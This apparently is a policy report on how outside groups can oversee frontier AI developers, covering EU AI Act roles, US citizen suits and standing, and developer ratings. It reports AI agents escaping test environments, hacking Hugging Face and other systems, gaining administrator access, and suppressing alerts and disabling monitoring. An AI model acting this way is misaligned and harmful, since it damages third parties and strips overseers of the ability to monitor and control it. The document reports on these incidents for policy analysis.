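Random selection would reduce the organiser's influence over who takes part, but small groups could still go unheard. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including none of its members (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some, but on average only ten, too few to win a vote. Cohen and Suzor similarly argue that a threat to something everyone values, such as freedom from harassment, may not worry the majority if it falls mainly on a minority. They want people outside these exercises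 to be able to contest the results, which requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers and independent sources of information.

A citizens' panel could help decide how much risk the public should accept, or which safeguards are worth their cost. It is poorly suited to oversight that lasts for years, which requires someone to read each incident report and remember the developer's earlier promises.

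A permanent board can do that, but its value depends on who appoints it. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of the board acknowledges that Meta chose many of the first members and is still the only contributor to the trust that funds it. The board now recruits its own members. The founding member believes it has stayed independent and proposes it as a model for AI, with open nominations from around the world and money from a fund supported by the whole industry. Letting a board recruit its own members removes the company's direct control, but it also allows existing members to choose people like themselves, so outsiders would need some way to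 challenge an appointment.

### Disputes over who is missing

Groups concerned with present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, often argue that AI policy leaves them out. Partnership on AI's *Meaningful AI Policy Requires Inclusive, Multistakeholder Participation* (2024) notes that its chief executive was one of few civil society voices at the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the United States, a group of senators held nine forums with witnesses from inside and outside industry before publishing a roadmap for AI policy. More than a dozen civil society groups responded with their own report, which put more weight on racial justice, privacy and climate change. Attending the forums had not given them much influence over the roadmap. Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, also argues that technical fixes can fail when used alone. If only some AI-generated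 images are labelled, for instance, viewers may trust the unlabelled ones more.

Groups that focus on catastrophic risk have a different case for the seat. People already harmed by an AI system can complain, sue or speak to a journalist, but nobody can report an injury from a disaster that has not happened. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon also takes specialist knowledge that a civil rights organisation may not have. If one representative has to cover every harm, a developer can offer progress on a visible problem in return for the representative's silence on an obscure one.

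The second argument is stronger for a law limited to catastrophic risk. Groups concerned with discrimination or privacy need the equivalent role under the laws that govern those harms. They can fairly complain about how legislators chose which harms to cover, but a representative who enters after the law passes cannot settle that complaint. These groups should also be able to submit evidence, since knowing how people actually use a system can reveal a weak safeguard.

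Another dispute is whether groups funded by the industry should be eligible. The NAIC does not admit organisations that receive significant funding from insurers, according to United Policyholders' *NAIC names 34 insurance consumer representatives for 2019* (2019). The argument for copying this rule is that a group may soften its criticism to keep a donor, even without an explicit bargain. The argument against is that a strict ban might leave only groups that cannot understand the files. Even the NAIC was looking for more applicants with expertise in property and casualty insurance last year (NAIC, 2025), and far fewer people can assess a frontier model.

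A group that a developer funds directly should not represent the public against that developer. A donor who holds shares in a developer has a weaker form of the same conflict, because the donor loses money if the group delays a product. Excluding every such donor could cut off much of the money for AI safety work, so limiting the share of a group's income that comes from these donors is more practical than a ban. A rival developer, like the flour millers in Ayres and Braithwaite's example, gains when the regulator catches a real violation. But it also gains from a remedy that is needlessly expensive for its competitor, and it may ignore the same fault in its own products. A group with a rival's backing could usefully submit evidence, but it should not negotiate the remedy.

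### Admitting and removing a representative

Insurance commentators have long objected that nobody elected consumer advocates and that it is unclear to whom they answer, as PropertyCasualty360's *A Seat at the Table* (2010) records. Published rules cannot replace an election, but they can give the public a way to check the choice. Before admitting a representative, the designer should check that:

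- the applicant's purpose matches the harm that the statute addresses
- identifiable people can hold its leaders to account, through membership, elections or regular public consultation
- it has staff who can understand technical and legal documents, or a budget to hire them
- it has disclosed its funders, its staff's shares in AI companies and their recent jobs, and its income from any one developer or investor is below a published limit
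- a body other than the regulator, the developers and the current representatives makes the decision, gives reasons and hears appeals
- at least one other qualified group can act without the first group's consent
- the appointment has a fixed term. The list in NAIC (2024), for example, shows two-year terms and each representative's areas of expertise.

The rules for removal should specify that:

- hidden funding, a serious breach of confidentiality, long inactivity or the loss of any real link to the people represented is a ground for removal
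- criticising the regulator, refusing a settlement or losing a case is not
- a rival group or a member of the public can ask for a review
- the representative sees the allegations, can reply, and keeps access to the files until the decision unless the allegation is a leak
- a reserve takes over at once, so that a developer gains nothing from an empty seat.

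## Formal standing before the regulator under the EU AI Act

A representative who passes these checks still needs standing, a recognised right to make a regulator or a court consider one's complaint. The EU AI Act is a good place to look for standing because the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has strong powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Four kinds of outsider can approach the AI Office: a scientific panel, an advisory forum, companies that build on someone else's model, and members of the public. Insiders have a separate, anonymous whistleblower channel.

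### The scientific panel

The panel of experts advises the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. Under Article 68 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), the Commission selects the panel's members for their technical expertise. Members must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who apply through a public call and serve renewable two-year terms. If suitable people apply, the Commission must appoint between one and three from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

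Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, writes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national governments insisted on these quotas. He doubted that every small country had an expert on frontier AI, and he wanted people who had tested models from outside the companies. The panel's membership partly addresses his concerns. All 27 EU countries have a member, but the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* also lists Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the evaluator Apollo Research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair.

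Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The rule is less clear about a member whose employer tests models for developers. When the Commission hires an expert to evaluate a model, it must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

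The panel depends heavily on the regulator. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, assigns tasks and helps run the secretariat. It can dismiss members who lose their independence or breach confidentiality. Criticising the AI Office is not a ground for dismissal, but the rules set no criteria for renewing a member's term. In tripartism, an outside group watches the regulator, whereas legislators created this panel to support the AI Office's monitoring, as the European Commission's *Recital 151* explains, and let the Commission choose its members.

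### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model from the panel to the AI Office. Panel members can start preparing one at any time without the Commission's permission. However, the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they work unpaid on alerts they initiate. Issuing an alert requires a simple majority of all members, or 31 of the 60. The Commission justifies this threshold by citing the consequences an alert can have for a developer.

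The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two grounds. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. An alert must contain:

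- a point of contact at the developer
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons
- anything else the panel considers relevant, including evidence it gathered itself.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request documents, evaluate the model or require the developer to act. If it decides to do none of these, it closes the alert. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks then start when the information arrives. The rules do not limit how often it can ask.

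The Future of Life Institute, in an overview of the Act's enforcement, argues that the short deadline makes alerts particularly useful. But the deadline guarantees only a quick decision, which may not lead to an investigation. The rules also do not require the AI Office to explain why it closes an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information.

### From first evidence to a fine

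Suppose a panel member tests the public version of a model and finds that it sometimes escapes its test environment and attacks other computers. Something similar happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

A panel member may want to see a developer's internal logs, but the panel cannot demand them. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the support of 20 members to ask the AI Office for help. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can request the documents from the developer, but only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read them. At least 28 of the 31 members who must vote for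 an alert would therefore do so without seeing this evidence.

It is also unclear how members who act on their own initiative would get a rapporteur, because the Commission or the secretariat appoints rapporteurs. Without one, they would have to rely on tests of the public version, published research and hearings. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing, where civil society groups could give evidence.

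The AI Office may close the alert even if 31 members support it. Members cannot then publish the developer's confidential documents, though the rules would probably allow them to publish their tests of the public version. If the AI Office proceeds, it informs the AI Board, which represents national governments. After consulting the chair, the secretariat chooses a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures.

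The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the Board. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards, but the panel has no guaranteed place in it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, and can hire panel members directly as evaluators.

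If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In an urgent case, it can keep the model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

To fine a developer, the Commission must show that the developer broke the Act's rules, failed to supply information or access, or ignored a required measure. Showing that a model is dangerous is not enough. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation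 in Illinois. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act.

The panel has no stated right to comment before the Commission closes a case. Developers can inspect the Commission's file but not the panel's internal documents, which gives the panel some protection from them.

### The record since August 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. On 31 July the Commission published the complaints channel for companies that build on someone else's model. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic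 had disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during tests.

The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists no qualified alert. The panel may still have issued one, because the rules do not clearly require the Commission to publish alerts. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, predicts that orders to correct violations will outnumber large fines in the first year. If he is right, the public may learn little about what prompted the AI Office to act, since a developer can change its conduct without a published decision.

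### The advisory forum

The forum is the main formal place for civil society, which shares it with industry. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Commission appoints members for two-year terms and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The members elect two co-chairs and meet at least twice a year. They may write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the Board asks, but the Act gives them no power to start an investigation. The only document they must publish unprompted is an annual report, which they could use to record advice the Commission ignored.

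According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. Five permanent members, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies, sit alongside them. The forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026).

Civil society groups object to the delay in setting up the Advisory Forum and to the balance between industry and civil society. In EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum*, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the AI Office had discussed changes to the Act with a small group of mostly industry representatives. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) says the Commission took nine months after applications closed to select members. By then, the forum had missed the consultations on high-risk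 systems and on amendments to the Act. ECNL, which works on civil society law and has a staff member on the forum, counts 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total.

That count is only a rough guide to the forum's balance, because academics may also defend the public interest and a registered non-profit can be a trade association. But even a forum with equal numbers on each side could not write an opinion on a dangerous model unless the Commission or the Board asked for one.

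### Complaints by companies and the public

A downstream provider, meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model, can complain directly to the European Commission that the model's developer broke the Act. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers the documentation and copyright duties that apply to every developer, and the extra duties on risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most advanced models. The complaint must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess it. If it leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing them.

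These companies are well placed to notice violations because they receive technical documentation from the developer and use the model every day, much as the flour millers in Ayres and Braithwaite's example knew the wheat trade. But they depend on the developer's product and cannot complain anonymously. A company is also more likely to complain about missing documentation, which costs it money, than about a catastrophic risk that falls mostly on other people.

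Everyone else has a weaker right. Under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 85* sets out. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about the duties of general-purpose model developers. A civil society group therefore cannot use it to report that a developer neglected its risk assessment.

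Third parties may have an indirect route to the Commission. The Future of Life Institute argues that Article 85 does not expressly limit complaints to AI systems. A national authority that received a complaint about a model could ask the Commission to use its powers, if the authority needed this for its own work. The Institute acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this reading in practice.

The legislators gave the public only a modest right because existing law already offers effective remedies to people harmed by AI systems, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* explains. This reasoning is reasonable for someone who has lost a job or been denied a loan because of a faulty system, but not for a catastrophic risk that has yet to harm anyone.

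The Commission has promised "increased trust" to developers that follow its code of practice, and plans to focus on whether they keep to it. The Future of Life Institute argues that outsiders could alert the Commission to problems that this lighter supervision misses.

### Stronger rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives outsiders more standing than the AI Act does. Under its Article 40, a national regulator can approve a "vetted researcher" who belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses their funding and can keep data secure. Very large platforms and search engines must then provide the data needed to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

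The scientific panel has no equivalent right. It needs 20 votes to request information, only a few members may read that information, and the panel's confidentiality rules prevent them from publishing it. A vetted researcher can choose the question and needs no votes from colleagues. The vetted-researcher model would suit frontier AI if the regulator could restrict the publication of dangerous details, such as instructions for making a weapon.

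Article 22 of the Digital Services Act creates "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator certifies as expert at finding illegal content. Platforms must give their reports priority and decide on them without undue delay, though they need not remove the content. The AI Act does not require developers to give any outside organisation's reports similar priority. Trusted flagging would be harder to apply to frontier AI than to platforms, because flaggers report particular posts that may be illegal, while a weakness in a model may break no rule. Platform users can also complain to a national regulator about any breach of the Digital Services Act, while under the AI Act only downstream providers have an explicit right to complain about general-purpose models.

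### The three powers compared

The table compares these roles on the three powers that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public interest groups.

| Role | Covers general-purpose models? | Information | Seat in negotiations | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Yes | Partial: can request documents, but the AI Office may refuse | Partial: advises on measures once the AI Office acts | None: can trigger a decision, but not an investigation |
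| Advisory forum | Yes, when the Commission or Board asks | None by right | None: gives general advice | None |
| Downstream provider | Yes | Partial: technical documentation from the developer | Partial: a hearing before the Commission closes its case | None: can complain |
| Public and civil society | Not clearly | None | None | None: can complain about AI systems |
| Vetted researcher (Digital Services Act) | No, covers very large platforms and search engines | Strong: data for approved research | None | None |
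| Trusted flagger (Digital Services Act) | No, covers online platforms | None | None | None: platforms must give its reports priority |

No role under the AI Act has a full version of any of the three powers. The panel comes closest, but its influence depends on whether the AI Office is willing to act. If a developer captured the AI Office, officials could close every alert without giving reasons, and the public might never learn about the alerts. Two modest changes would make this harder. One is to publish each alert with the reasons for closing it, leaving out dangerous and confidential details. The other is to open the downstream providers' complaint channel to qualified public interest groups.

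## Standing in court: citizen suits and private rights of action

None of the roles in the EU AI Act lets an outsider take a developer to court. American environmental law has given private groups this power for half a century through the citizen suit, in which a private person sues to enforce a public statute, usually after notifying the government. Phillis reports in *Waiting 26 years ‘for this shoe to drop’* (2026) that Congress wrote citizen suits into the main environmental laws because it knew that the government had too few resources to pursue every polluter and was sometimes the polluter itself.

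### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Water Act shows the usual design. Suppose a factory's permit limits how much mercury it can release into a river, and the factory exceeds the limit month after month. Someone who fishes in the river can enforce the permit as follows:

1. They send a notice to the factory, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait 60 days. The factory can use this time to comply, and officials can decide to act.
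2. If the EPA or the state is already pursuing the factory diligently in court, they cannot bring a separate suit, but they can join a government case in federal court.
3. Otherwise they can sue. They must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the act does not cover violations wholly in the past.
4. If they win, the court can order the factory to comply and fine it more than $60,000 a day for each violation. The fine goes to the US Treasury.
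5. The court can also order the factory to pay their legal fees.

Violations are fairly easy to prove in these suits because factories must measure their own discharges and file public reports. A group only has to compare the reports with the permit. Proving a violation would be much harder under Illinois's SB 315, since outsiders cannot read the incident reports. The rule on past violations would also be a problem, because a model can escape and do damage within days, and the violation may end long before the 60 days have passed.

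Two other kinds of lawsuit let private people enforce the law. Some statutes create a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue the violator directly. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

| | Citizen suit | Private right of action | Whistleblower's suit for the government |
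|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Someone whom the violation affects | Someone whom the violation injured | Someone with information about fraud on the government |
| Who gets the money | The Treasury | The plaintiff | The government, with usually 15–30% for the whistleblower |
| Government's control | Can block the suit by prosecuting first | Little or none | Can take over the suit or seek its dismissal |
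| Possible use in AI | Making a developer publish its framework | Compensation for a company that an AI agent hacked | A developer that lied about safety to win a federal contract |

### How much enforcement the suits supply

Citizen suits have forced heavily polluting oil and gas operations to pay millions of dollars and ensured that Flint, Michigan, would replace its lead pipes, according to Phillis. One group, Tennessee Riverkeeper, has filed 31 suits under the Clean Water Act since 2010, about two a year. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents a town the group sued over sewage, argues that unelected activists are repeatedly forcing others to spend money defending themselves.

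Counting suits cannot settle that argument, because a group that files often may have found many violations. The successes are selected examples, so they show that citizen suits can achieve a great deal, but not what share of all enforcement comes from them or how often groups abuse them.

The fine in a citizen suit goes to the Treasury and the fees go to the plaintiff's lawyers, so both sides can gain from a settlement with generous fees and a small fine. The Clean Water Act guards against this by giving the Justice Department and the EPA 45 days to review a proposed settlement before a court approves it.

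### A citizen suit against an AI company

The NAACP, an American civil rights group, is suing Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, under the Clean Air Act. It accuses the company of running dozens of gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre. State regulators had accepted that the turbines needed no permits because they were on trailers and therefore mobile. Each one weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

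In June 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI and have the suit dismissed. It argued that the EPA had chosen not to enforce the law against xAI, and submitted a Pentagon declaration that the military relied on the company's model. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join but refused to dismiss the suit. She found that the act does not let the government end a citizen suit on its own (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). She wrote that Congress wanted individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act (Mississippi Today, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026).

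Eleven days later, Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. The company had argued that citizen suits unconstitutionally hand the president's enforcement power to private groups. Brown answered that the plaintiffs sue in their own name and seek penalties "that redress harm to themselves", as The Vanguard USA reported in *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

Tripartism is meant for this situation. A government that depends on a company's product has a reason to be lenient, and here a third party could continue its suit without the government's consent. But this power may not last. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) that the two rulings set up an appeal. Phillis counts four pending federal cases that challenge citizen suits, and legal experts think the Supreme Court is more likely than ever to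 side with the challengers.

### Who can enforce the AI safety laws

No state law on frontier AI allows citizen suits. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all leave enforcement of their safety duties to the state's attorney general, though SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation. Congress has not passed a comparable law. Two Senate bills from September 2025 take different approaches to enforcement. One would require developers to submit models to federal testing, and the other would let people sue over harmful AI products.

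| Law or bill | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Can members of the public sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | No |
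| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Federal government | At least $1 million a day for deploying a model outside the testing programme | No |
| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill) | US and state attorneys general, and injured people | Mainly damages and court orders | Yes, if an AI product harmed them |

Even the AI LEAD Act would not let a public interest group sue over a missing safety report, because it requires someone to have suffered harm. Under the state laws, a group that finds a violation can complain to the attorney general, as one watchdog has done under SB 53, but it cannot sue if the attorney general does nothing.

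### Why federal courts require an injury

Adding a citizen suit to a federal AI law would not be enough. The US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must show three things:

- an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent
- that the defendant's conduct caused it
- that a court ruling would probably remedy it.

Three Supreme Court cases show how demanding the injury requirement is. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged a rule that they said would endanger animals abroad. Two of them had travelled to see the animals and hoped to return some day. The Court found these plans too vague, and held that Congress cannot let everyone sue merely because the government is not following the law.

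In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a company had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge found no proof of damage to the river, but the Supreme Court let the case proceed because local people had stopped fishing and swimming there out of reasonable fear. It also held that fines paid to the Treasury could help the plaintiffs by deterring further pollution.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the test for standing stricter. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the false information to businesses for only 1,853 of them. The Court ruled that the other 6,332 people could not claim damages, because an error in a file that nobody had seen was not a concrete injury.

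A missing safety report resembles the unseen file, in that a plaintiff would struggle to say how the breach had hurt them. Catastrophic risk is difficult for a different reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's negligence raises the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.2%. That is 1,000 more expected deaths a year, yet no individual can show that their own death is imminent, and everyone can make the same complaint.

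A lawyer in Hawaii encountered these problems when he sued to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted more safety measures. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed his complaint, quoting a California judge who had told the plaintiffs in an earlier AI case that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The judge in Hawaii found the alleged harms speculative and noted how often the complaint said something "could" or "may" happen. The plaintiff's expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI would not have removed the danger either, since other companies could have gone on offering similar systems.

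The judge let the Hawaii plaintiff amend most of his claims. The plaintiff filed a new complaint and asked for a restraining order, and in October 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to respond to the request, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). The same obstacle can defeat more ordinary claims. The law blog Inside Class Actions describes a privacy suit over Google's Gemini that failed because the plaintiffs identified data the model could have accessed, but none that it had accessed.

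Some parties could still meet the injury requirement and sue a developer. A company whose servers an AI agent has broken into, for example, has an obvious injury. But it would be suing after the break-in, which a safety law is supposed to prevent.

### Ways round the requirement

The federal standing rule does not bind state courts, so a state legislature could let any qualified group enforce its AI law without proving an injury. Illinois has come close to this with its law on fingerprints and face scans. Its Supreme Court held in 2019 that people could sue under that law even if the violation had caused them no further harm.

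California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation could meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument a year later in a case about abortion pills.

Four non-profits are now relying on California's more generous rule. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company in San Francisco. They say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of the companies' models (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They want the court to ban the companies from developing or deploying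 anything more capable than their current best models (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They argue that the companies' conduct is unfair because it violates the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI.

This route has two weaknesses. First, SB 53 leaves its penalties to the attorney general, and the companies can argue that a private suit should not bypass that choice. Second, the request would freeze most of an industry, and a judge may hesitate to grant it even if they would readily order a company to publish a missing report.

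**Assigning the government's claim.** In 2000, the US Supreme Court allowed whistleblowers to sue under the False Claims Act because the government, the injured party, had in effect assigned them part of its claim. A legislature could similarly promise a public interest group a share of any penalty a developer owes. But assignment can also strengthen the government's control over the suit. In *Polansky* (2023), the Supreme Court let the Justice Department dismiss a whistleblower's suit over the whistleblower's objection. The department relied on this case when it tried to end the NAACP's suit. A share of the penalty might also attract plaintiffs who care more about money than safety.

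**Informational injury.** In 1998, the Supreme Court let voters sue when they could not get information about political spending that they believed the law required an organisation to disclose. If an AI statute gave everyone a right to read a developer's safety framework, someone who needed the framework might be able to sue a developer that did not publish it. *TransUnion* makes this less certain, because the Court looked for evidence that the missing information had harmed the plaintiffs. These suits would also cover only documents that the public has a right to see, so they could force a developer to publish its framework but not to follow it.

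### California's suit against OpenAI

An attorney general does not need a personal injury to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. Four days after the non-profits filed their case, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*:

- OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents access other organisations' systems without permission.
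- Its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

Neither claim is a direct action for SB 53's penalties. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later.

The complaint focuses mainly on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, alleging that about 700 agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked the company for roughly two and a half days. Bonta calls this "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes and had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI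 over Hugging Face hack*.

The complaint covers several other incidents:

- In June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites.
- Agents accessed code databases and other organisations' websites without permission.
- Agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems.
- In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

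Much of this evidence came from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were confirmed cyberattacks. The Attorney General's office says third parties also identified some of the attacks, and it has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

The state had opened a formal investigation in September. Around the end of that month, it served a subpoena about OpenAI's wider cybersecurity risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). If an attorney general with a subpoena got only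 this, a public interest group with no legal powers could expect even less.

OpenAI denies that it stonewalled the state. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), the company says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. It also says it published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, argued that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

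California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. The total could be much higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person OpenAI misled.

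Court orders may matter more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents. He also said that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial might keep much of that evidence private. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

Other states are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If the judge grants the request, which is still pending, the court will have created a role for third parties that Florida's legislature has not.

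### For and against private enforcement

California's suit weakens the case for private enforcement in one respect, because it shows that a public official will sue a leading developer. But the suit began four months after the attack on Hugging Face, in the developer's home state, and under an attorney general who had made AI a priority. A different attorney general could have ignored the same facts, and nobody else could then have enforced SB 53's safety duties. Attorneys general also have many other laws to enforce and may lack staff who understand frontier models. A group with the right to sue could supply attention and expertise.

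Opponents of citizen suits reply that voters can remove a government that enforces the law badly, but not an advocacy group. They also argue that enforcement means balancing interests such as national security, which a group with a single cause has no reason to do. The NAACP's case shows why this argument needs limits, because the government cited national security in seeking to have a suit about air pollution dismissed.

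Private suits can also produce penalties out of proportion to the harm. The restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe over $17 billion under Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans, because the state's Supreme Court treated every scan of an employee's fingerprint as a separate violation. The legislature changed the law in 2024 so that each person could recover only once.

The strongest objection to letting third parties sue frontier AI developers is that it could make developers less candid. A developer that feared lawsuits might make the promises in its framework vaguer, or stop recording near misses because a plaintiff could later demand the records in discovery. Ayres and Braithwaite's worry about zealous groups also applies here.

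These objections are much weaker for duties that a court can check without judging how safe a model is, such as publishing a framework, hiring an auditor and filing incident reports on time. A state could let qualified groups sue over breaches of these duties in its own courts, after 60 days' notice to the attorney general and with a cap on penalties. The right would have to cover past violations, since a developer could otherwise escape a suit by filing a late report during the notice period. The attorney general would keep the harder cases, such as those over whether a developer's safeguards were good enough.

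## Rating developers from public information

A group with no right to sue and no access to a developer's files can still read what the developer publishes, compare it with what the developer does, and publicise the result. Its main sources are news reports, safety frameworks, policies on matters such as whistleblowing, and system cards, in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Some groups use this material to score developers, while others track individual promises and note when a developer changes or breaks one.

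### The AI Safety Index

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. The July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. The Institute's staff gather evidence on each indicator and send every company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the domains they know best, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

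| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ | Yes |
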